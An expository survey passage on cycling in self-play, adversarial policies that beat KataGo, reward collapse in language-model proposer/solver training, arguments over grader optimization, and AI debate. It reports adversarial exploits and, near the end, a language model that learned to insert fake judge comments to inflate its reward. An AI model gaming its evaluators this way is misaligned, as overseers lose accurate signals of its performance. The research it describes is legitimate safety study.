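How much this matters depends on how cyclic real games are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It is narrow at the highest skill levels, where skill decides nearly everything, and at the lowest, among strategies that try to lose.

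"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early stones to encode which strategy it is following. The players then look up which strategy is supposed to win and play to produce that result. No sensible player would do this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training would encounter them.

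The better evidence comes from sampled agents. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They calculated the Nash equilibrium of the table of results between agents, grouped the agents it used into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. In all nine real games they studied, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels. In Blotto, by contrast, the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

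They then simulated training with a population of fixed size, each time replacing the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best agent in almost every experiment. The result is less certain for full-sized Go, because the experiments used small samples of enormous games and the Go board was only three points by three.

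### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build armies without seeing most of what the opponent is doing, and many of its strategies counter one another. DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It trained in a league that regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

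The league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, the ones intended for use, spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Each time the program saved a copy of a main exploiter, it reset that exploiter to a network that imitated human players. It sometimes did the same with league exploiters. An exploiter could therefore specialize in one trick without becoming a good all-round player.

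Main agents met difficult past opponents more often. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, the program weighted that opponent by (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, opponents beaten 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Ordinary fictitious play would give each a third, wasting many games on an opponent the agent could learn little from.

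Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the league in smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. The population score in the table is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each uses its players in the best possible proportions.

| Agents in the league | Main agent's rating | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
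| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

In another comparison, pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, just below the 1540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But its win rate against its toughest earlier version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so the ratings reflected almost none of the forgetting. Fictitious play, which trains against all past versions equally, forgot much less than self-play but reached a rating of only 1143.

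Training a league takes a lot of compute, and a smaller league may not work as well. *TStarBot-X* (2020) found that a reduced copy of AlphaStar's league kept improving its agents but produced little strategic variety. Leagues also don't guarantee an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports experiments in which league training and a related population method generally made agents harder to exploit, but a newly trained exploiter won more than half its games against every one of those agents.

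Training may not require a population of agents in some games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by self-play without a population and held first place on the public ladder for two months. The ranking is strong evidence of skill against people and existing programs, but the ladder doesn't include opponents trained to beat this agent.

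### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents in simulated sports. The victims were robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play against random old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. A frozen victim is a fixed part of the environment, so training the adversary becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

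In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, though it lost to the normal blocker in 78% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay still were also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

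Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting. When Gleave and colleagues froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. The retraining did have some effect, since the new adversaries had to use a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them.

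These victims had trained against past versions of their opponents, but those versions were not varied enough. They had all learned to play the sport in roughly the intended way, and none had explored lying on the floor. A victim could even be at a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to its own policy, and still lose to an adversary that began training from a very different starting point.

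### Beating KataGo with bad Go

The simulated robots might have been vulnerable because they were not very good at their sports. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of attack on KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play that is far stronger than any human professional.

The adversary trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

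The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues added the rule and trained a second adversary, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

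The table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the rule. A visit is one step of the search KataGo runs before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

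Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Their training rewarded them only for beating KataGo, and exploiting one reliable blunder by KataGo was enough for that, so they never learned sound play. An amateur who sees that the ring is in danger protects it, and the adversary has no other way to win. A Go expert on the team also learned the adversary's method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

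KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, which makes a cycle that includes a superhuman player. Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against the spinning-top picture, in which such cycles fade near the highest skill levels. Czarnecki and colleagues had sampled search programs that were playing either to win or to lose, and such a sample is unlikely to contain an agent specialized in exploiting one opponent's blind spot. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that an agent that looks inferior to all the others may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has sampled.

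### Defences that hold until the next attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions where the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon beat the original adversary almost every time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

For the second defence, they repeated a cycle over nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest frozen adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

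| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
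| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when its victim used 4,096 visits. But it won 81% when the victim used 512 visits, and reaching that level took less than 5% of the victim's computing budget. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but difficult to defend against the next one, even if it was just another version of the ring that people could handle as easily as the first.

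The transformer result shows that convolution isn't responsible, so self-play is a likely cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither tries to attack them, and their games do little to correct the error.

In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. These results don't show whether an adversary trained against the new networks could beat them. The earlier transformer was also strong, but an adversary could still beat it easily.

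Self-play can reduce exploitability in smaller games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, using a form of self-play designed to approach equilibrium, then trained exploiters against frozen versions of the agent. In a small three-player game, exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones.

### The cross-play table

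To see whether training has cycled or forgotten, an experimenter can save versions along the way and have each one play every other. In the rock-paper-scissors example, where each version is the best response to the last, the table looks like this, with results from the row's point of view:

| | 1 (rock) | 2 (paper) | 3 (scissors) | 4 (rock) | 5 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rock) | draw | loss | win | draw | loss |
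| 2 (paper) | win | draw | loss | win | draw |
| 3 (scissors) | loss | win | draw | loss | win |
| 4 (rock) | draw | loss | win | draw | loss |
| 5 (paper) | win | draw | loss | win | draw |

Entries below the diagonal are games against older versions, so steady progress would make them all wins. Here only those just below the diagonal are all wins, and the pattern repeats every three versions. Forgetting without a regular cycle would appear as scattered losses further from the diagonal.

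The idea comes from evolutionary robotics in the 1990s, when researchers evolved robots to chase and evade one another. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller plotted how the best individuals of each generation did against opponents from earlier ones. Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi held a "master tournament" between the best predators and the best prey of every generation.

AlphaStar's table shows the main agents improving while the exploiters they trained against cycled heavily. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Counting only matchups with a win rate of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles among the main agents alone, and about 3 million that included at least one exploiter.

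A table of results between saved versions can show no cycling or forgetting and still miss an exploit, because it covers only those versions. In the Go arms race, given a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries beat earlier versions of KataGo, so the table showed little sign of cycling or forgetting. But it didn't include the adversary that won 81% of its games against the final version, because that adversary had trained outside the race.

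## Language models that set problems for themselves

Developers now use self-play to teach language models to reason, with one role writing problems and another solving them. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, but with these problems there may be nothing to ensure that a problem makes sense or that its official answer is right, so the roles can earn reward in ways that Go players can't.

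### Two rewards for one problem

In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. The computer runs the program to get the correct output, which the solver has to predict. (In two other kinds of task, the solver finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program from examples.) Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Leaving aside some penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, Zhao and colleagues define the rewards as

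solver's reward = 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, but 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. The proposer earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never gets right, because they offer little to learn from. If at least one attempt succeeds, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1, so the objectives are opposed on that task. An impossible task gives both roles 0, so the objectives are divergent overall.

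Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the program that checks answers. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, then

solver's reward = 1 for an answer that matches, 0 for any other

proposer's reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The proposer receives a reward of 1 if five of the ten answers match, 0.4 if eight do and 0 if all ten do. Its reward is reduced for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The two rewards rise together until half the answers match and conflict beyond that point, so these objectives are divergent too. The roles train in turn, with one frozen while the other trains.

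A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after a fourth. The questions became harder, but the official answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues checked them against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. Wrong answers probably do not fully explain the decline. In a separate check, a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when 71% of its official answers were still right, while the larger model kept improving until only 49% were.

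*DARC* (2026) argues that this kind of training is inherently unstable because each role keeps changing the other's target. In its toy model, the solver's chance of success depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty, and the proposer does best when the two are equal. Every gain in ability therefore raises the best difficulty. This resembles the earlier chase between x and y, except that designers want this one to continue, as long as the questions are hard for a good reason.

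### Two roles in one set of parameters

R-Zero trains two models, but Absolute Zero uses one model with a different prompt for each role, so divergent objectives act on the same parameters. In principle, the model could raise the proposer's reward by becoming a worse solver, but the training method doesn't encourage this. The proposer update treats s as a fixed score and makes high-scoring tasks more likely, without calculating how the parameters affect s.

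If the updates did include that effect and the two rewards had equal weight, the total reward would be 1 for any task solved at least once. Training would then do almost nothing to improve the solver further. As with the gradient reversal layer, the printed objective is a single sum, but the updates don't follow its gradient.

Sharing parameters may still do harm. Huang and colleagues compared their two models with a single model playing both roles:

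| Round | Score, two models | Score, one model | Official answers right, two models | Official answers right, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

They suggest that a model answering its own questions is overconfident. But the comparison also doubles the total number of parameters, so it doesn't show that the two rewards conflicted.

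Other results favor sharing. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) argues that a proposer learning to write valid optimization problems also learns skills that the solver needs. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver role lowered the average score from 46.8 to 45.4, so the proposer's updates seem to have helped slightly. Unlike R-Zero, both systems run code to check their tasks.

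### A gate for tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the effect of checking tasks from the effect of the rewards. They trained a single 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function, an input and the output it claimed the function would give, and the solver predicted the output.

A gate controlled which tasks entered the solver's training pool. When on, it admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When off, it admitted anything the software could read as a task.

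The solver gave 16 answers to each task. In some configurations, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the true output and 0 otherwise. In others, it earned the share of the 16 answers that matched it, so an answer given 12 times earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight new attempts, with success judged against either the true output or the proposer's own claim.

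The researchers repeated all seven configurations on a twin task in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the twin.

| Gate | Proposer graded against | Solver graded on | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
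| On | Truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the model learned the Python task under every combination of rewards tested, even when the solver's reward did not use the truth. Python accuracy fell almost to zero under all of them when the gate was off.

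When neither reward depended on the truth and the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test problems hardly changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 when the gate let through 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. The collapse did not show in an average that included other kinds of test problem, which was still slightly above its starting level at 40%.

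### Agreement on wrong answers

Solvers graded on agreement collapsed because agreeing is easier than being right. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers to a task are "4" and the other four all differ. Each answer earns the fraction of the 16 that match it, so each "4" earns 0.75, above the average reward of 0.58, and each of the others earns 0.06. GRPO therefore makes "4" more likely and the other answers less likely, even if one of them is correct. Once all 16 answers are the same, they all earn the average reward of 1, and the solver learns nothing more from the task.

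With the gate off, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The solver's answers agreed with each other almost completely and were almost all wrong. With the gate on, the gap stayed small.

When the gate was off and the solver was graded on agreement, the Python collapse came sooner if the proposer was graded against the truth than if it was graded against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that access to the truth led the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, which let the solver quickly converge on a shared answer.

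The evidence for this explanation is thin. Elsewhere the paper argues that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which predicts the opposite. On the twin task, the proposer graded against the truth also ended with the better solver (0.38 versus 0.18). The faster collapse may therefore be specific to Python or to those runs.

Solvers graded on the truth failed on Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs with unpredictable output, such as those that depend on Python's built-in hash of a word, which normally changes each time the program starts. These tasks filled the pool, and the solver's reward stopped carrying useful information.

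In the twin language, which can't produce ambiguous outputs, solvers graded on the truth stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, while those graded on agreement fell well below theirs. The test had only 150 problems per run, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.58 could be chance, but the drop to 0.18 is too large to be.

### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer can also fail by writing the same few kinds of question. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN, but the proposer has no training data to match, and the harm is that the solver runs out of new things to learn. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that most of the loss of variety in R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording did not detect it because the questions were still worded differently.

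Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens in each batch, except those needed for formatting. The proposer can't rely on one fixed phrasing, because some of its words may be unavailable in the next batch. They applied vocabulary dropout while training the proposer and while generating questions for the solver.

The 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.9% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Five rounds of ordinary self-play raised this to only 39.4%, while five rounds with 25% of tokens blocked raised it to 43.8%. For the 4-billion-parameter solver, blocking 15% of tokens raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. The larger model's improvement is encouraging, though scores on some benchmarks varied considerably across the three repetitions.

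Loss of variety in a model's output isn't good evidence of conflict between the roles. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell during Absolute Zero's training, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. It fell more slowly when the proposer role was frozen, but perhaps only because the shared parameters then received fewer updates.

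### Rewarding useful tasks

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to what the solver learns from it. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for tasks that should improve the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. It computes two gradients of the solver's loss, one on a correct solution to the new task and one on the reference solutions. The reward is their cosine similarity, which is positive if a small training step on the task would also reduce the loss on the reference solutions.

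Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0), and two tasks that the solver gets right half the time have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Absolute Zero's rule gives both tasks a reward of 0.5, while CompassPlay gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. CompassPlay still requires tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all.

In the coding experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model played both roles, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Average accuracy with CompassPlay was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under Absolute Zero's reward. The coding gain is clearer, because the mathematics scores varied by about 3 points between CompassPlay's three runs.

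The new reward brings the proposer's objective closer to the designer's, but the proposer can still exploit it. In a second experiment, one model wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and another model proved them. The proposer received a theorem the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the theorem the proposer had received, and many differed from it only in names.

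Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. With this change, the method solved as many target theorems as the difficulty reward had in 150 iterations and used 40% less computing time, though each method was run only once.

### Collusion or conflict

The collapses in *Survive or Collapse* end at nearly the same Python accuracy, but they fall into two kinds based on their reward formulas. When both roles are graded against the truth, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward always add up to 1, so the objectives are exactly opposed. An unpredictable program then earns the proposer close to 1 and the solver close to 0, so the proposer gains directly from the solver's failure, as a curious agent gains from coin flips its predictor can't learn to predict.

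*Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar exploit, in which the proposer creates false difficulty by writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. To prevent this, it rewards the proposer only for tasks that pass a quality filter. *Search Self-play* (2025) makes the proposer and solver cooperate as well as compete. The solver tries to find answers by searching, but it also has to answer from supplied documents, which tests whether the question has a usable answer.

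In the agreement collapse, both roles can score highly at once. If the solver gives the same wrong answer 16 times, it earns 1 for each. A proposer graded against the truth also earns 1, because the solver's success rate is zero. This outcome undermines only the designer's aim. It is closer to collusion than to conflict, although nothing indicates that the roles coordinate. The solver's answers agree with one another, and the proposer only supplies the tasks.

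An experimenter needs each role's reward and an outside measure of accuracy to distinguish conflict from collusion. In conflict, one reward rises as the other falls, while in collusion both rewards are high and accuracy is low. Neither accuracy nor the solver's reward is enough alone, since successful training also produces a high reward.

Changing the rewards gives stronger evidence. On the twin task, with the gate off and the proposer graded against the truth, rewarding the solver for truth instead of agreement made the objectives exactly opposed, yet final accuracy was higher (0.50 instead of 0.38). With the gate on, the exactly opposed pair had the best Python accuracy of all. Opposition therefore doesn't explain the agreement collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly traces self-confirming loops and loss of variety to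 weak checks on a system's output.

Even "collusion" may overstate the proposer's role. If the solver also collapsed when trained on a fixed pool of ungated tasks from a frozen proposer, the solver's own reward would be enough to explain the failure. None of the seven configurations tests this.

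## The dispute over building agents whose parts work against each other

Checking tasks prevented the collapse in self-play because a program could run the code. No program can check most of what people want from AI, so a person or a learned judge has to. Some AI safety researchers think that a capable agent will always find the judge's mistakes, and that nobody should therefore build an agent that tries to score well with a judge. Others think that parts with different objectives are useful or unavoidable, and two prominent proposals for supervising AI set models against each other.

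### Turner's case against grader optimization

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out the case against such agents in 2022, partly with Garrett Baker. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor that proposes plans and cares only about getting a high estimate. Turner calls this grader optimization. An agent that only wanted to find the plan Albert Einstein would rate highest would also count, since the grader need not be a separate device.

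Turner starts from the premise that such an actor will look for plans the grader overrates, because these can score higher than any plan that makes diamonds. Comparing more plans makes a large overestimate more likely, as it does when an actor follows a critic's ratings.

The next premise is that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. Turner was about 95% confident of this, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. Turner disputes the common hope that checking a plan is easier than producing one, arguing that it fails when the producer knows how the checker works and designs plans to get past it. Simpler goals wouldn't help, since a secure grader for planting flowers seems as hard to build as one for human values.

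Turner concludes that designers should abandon these agents instead of patching them with more or smarter graders. This would rule out agents that aim at human approval or at whatever an idealized human would approve of.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reviewed the evidence about insecure graders in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society. It subjectively rated the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and for debate, but low to medium for imitation learning, where a system gains little by fooling anyone. The attack on KataGo, an important part of the evidence, shows that a highly skilled system can still be insecure, but it doesn't show that security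 is impossible.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son, "value-child", cares about working hard, while the other, "evaluation-child", cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard.

At first both boys behave well. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends less time working. Much later, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such tricks, because scribbling isn't hard work.

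Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agreed that value-child could overrate a plan this badly, but replied that the child wouldn't seek out plans that he overrates.

The argument also draws on a principle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to harm or outwit them, because the design has already failed once such a search begins. The article compares such a design to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. In Turner's view, an actor and a grader waste effort in the same way, with the actor trying to deceive the grader and the grader trying not to be deceived. The principle isn't an objection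 to GANs, because their designers want the generator to succeed.

### Being shaped by a reward and aiming at it

Turner does not object to training with a grader. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up trash may learn to recognize trash, seek it out and put it away without caring about the reward itself. Designers could therefore use a grader in training and still end up with something like value-child.

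This view is contested. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an AI safety forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

Even if Turner's distinction is right, a grader's errors can still distort training. The image translators did not need a goal to learn to hide photographs in maps, because training strengthened whatever scored well, including what scored well by mistake. An actor that aims at high grades also searches for ways to get them, and that search could find errors that training never came across.

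### Objections and replies

One objection is that every capable planner searches for plans that score well on some learned evaluation. An agent might predict the results of many actions, rate each result with a value network and choose the action with the highest rating. Suppose it has learned to value diamonds, but its concept of a diamond also includes a fake that is easier to make. The search will then favor the fake, whether or not anyone calls the value network a grader.

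A defender of Turner's view replied that an intelligent agent also chooses what to think about. The defender argued that training had strengthened the agent's thoughts about geology, because they led to diamonds, and had given it no reason to look for flaws in its own concept of a diamond. The objector answered that new kinds of fake diamonds would become possible after training, and that training would have corrected the value network each time it accepted a fake without teaching the search to avoid fakes.

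Planners that use learned world models give the objection some support, because the robot-arm planner relied on missed grasps without any wish to cheat. But that planner did not decide what to think about, so its failures don't test the reply.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objected that removing the grader only hides the conflict. An agent that values diamonds directly will value them as it understands them, which may not be what its designers meant. If it makes something that fits its own concept of a diamond but not theirs, they will see an exploit, while the agent will see a clever way to make diamonds.

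Turner answers this kind of worry by imagining two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink and one who prefers white. Both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an agent aiming at estimates of diamonds would not. The comparison is persuasive only if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from ours about as little as pink diamonds differ from white ones.

Byrnes also suggested that Turner was really arguing against simple graders that never learn. Turner doubts that improving the grader alongside the actor would help, since a smarter actor would also be better at deceiving it. The experiments give each of them some support. A judge that kept learning prevented the runaway replies that appeared with a frozen judge, but KataGo still had exploitable weaknesses after nine rounds of training against adversaries.

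After talking with Byrnes, Turner clarified that an actor is a grader optimizer only when the grade is the main or only thing it optimizes. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer.

### Different training signals for different parts

Byrnes had earlier argued that one reward is often not enough for a whole agent, in response to a DeepMind paper that claimed it was. For example, a young songbird practices singing while an innate circuit in its brain scores each attempt. Rewarding good singing seems a sensible way to teach the bird, but if the same reward also guided its choice between practicing and looking for food, practice would be least attractive when the bird sang badly and needed it most.

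The solution is to use separate rewards. The part of the brain that controls the voice is rewarded for singing well, and the part that allocates time is rewarded for practicing when the singing is bad. Byrnes cites neuroscience research from 2011 as evidence that evolution arrived at this arrangement.

Under the formulas used for other systems, these objectives can be exactly opposed during practice. If the circuit scores a song at 0.3 out of 1, the voice part might receive a reward of 0.3 and the scheduling part 0.7. At a score of 0.9, they would receive 0.9 and 0.1. The conflict does no harm because the scheduling part controls only whether the bird practices. If its reward also trained the voice, the bird would learn to sing badly.

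Byrnes's other main example is a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound and sees a huge spider running toward him. If his whole brain learned by making frightening experiences less likely, he might learn to close the tent properly. He might also learn to hear scuttling as wind, which would prevent the fright without keeping the spider away. The part that judges danger must therefore learn from what is there, not from how safe its judgments make him feel. Actor-critic methods train the critic by the same rule.

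Byrnes would apply this to an AI that designs solar panels and talks to people about its work. If a reward for better panels also trained the part that chooses its words, that part could learn to manipulate people to get better panels built. Byrnes would train that part only for clear and honest communication, but has no specific plan for doing so. One reader argued that a single reward could eventually teach a bird that practice is worthwhile. Byrnes accepts that some single reward might produce any desired motivation, but doubts that designers could calculate that reward.

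This proposal conflicts with Turner's less than it might seem, because giving two parts different signals doesn't in itself reward either for fooling the other. But Byrnes does warn that parts of an agent could start to trick or hack each other, and calls this an obvious danger.

In later work on the brain, Byrnes advises against treating parts with different roles as rival agents. The work describes a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and is mostly fixed by genes. Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's desire to eat and desire to act on principle both ultimately come from innate drives in the steering subsystem, rather than one from each subsystem.

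On this account, the learning subsystem can't sustain a thought that the steering subsystem rates badly, and the steering subsystem doesn't understand the world or make plans. If someone decides to have their own steering subsystem surgically altered, that subsystem has rated the idea highly, so neither subsystem has outwitted the other. Byrnes compares them to two gears in one machine. This is a hypothesis rather than established neuroscience, but it shows why finding two training signals in a system would not establish that it contains two agents.

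### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents by self-play to argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, and they then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Each agent is meant to protect the judge from the other's lies, so the proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

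Suppose someone asks two agents where to go on vacation, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide by assessing that last point, without comparing everything about the two places. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a superhuman program's move in Go can watch two such programs play out the game and see which one wins.

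Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much debate could achieve. A judge who can do no more than quickly check a proposed answer is limited to the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. Real debaters and judges are far from perfect, so Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy.

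In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was 88.9% accurate when two agents with rival answers chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% without debate. The agents could mislead the judge through their choice of pixels, but could not lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues also foresaw a form of cycling, in which agents become honest, forget how to answer lies and then lose to dishonest opponents.

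In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker, frozen model as judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

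Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic, and after 30% of training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Training with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the stability.

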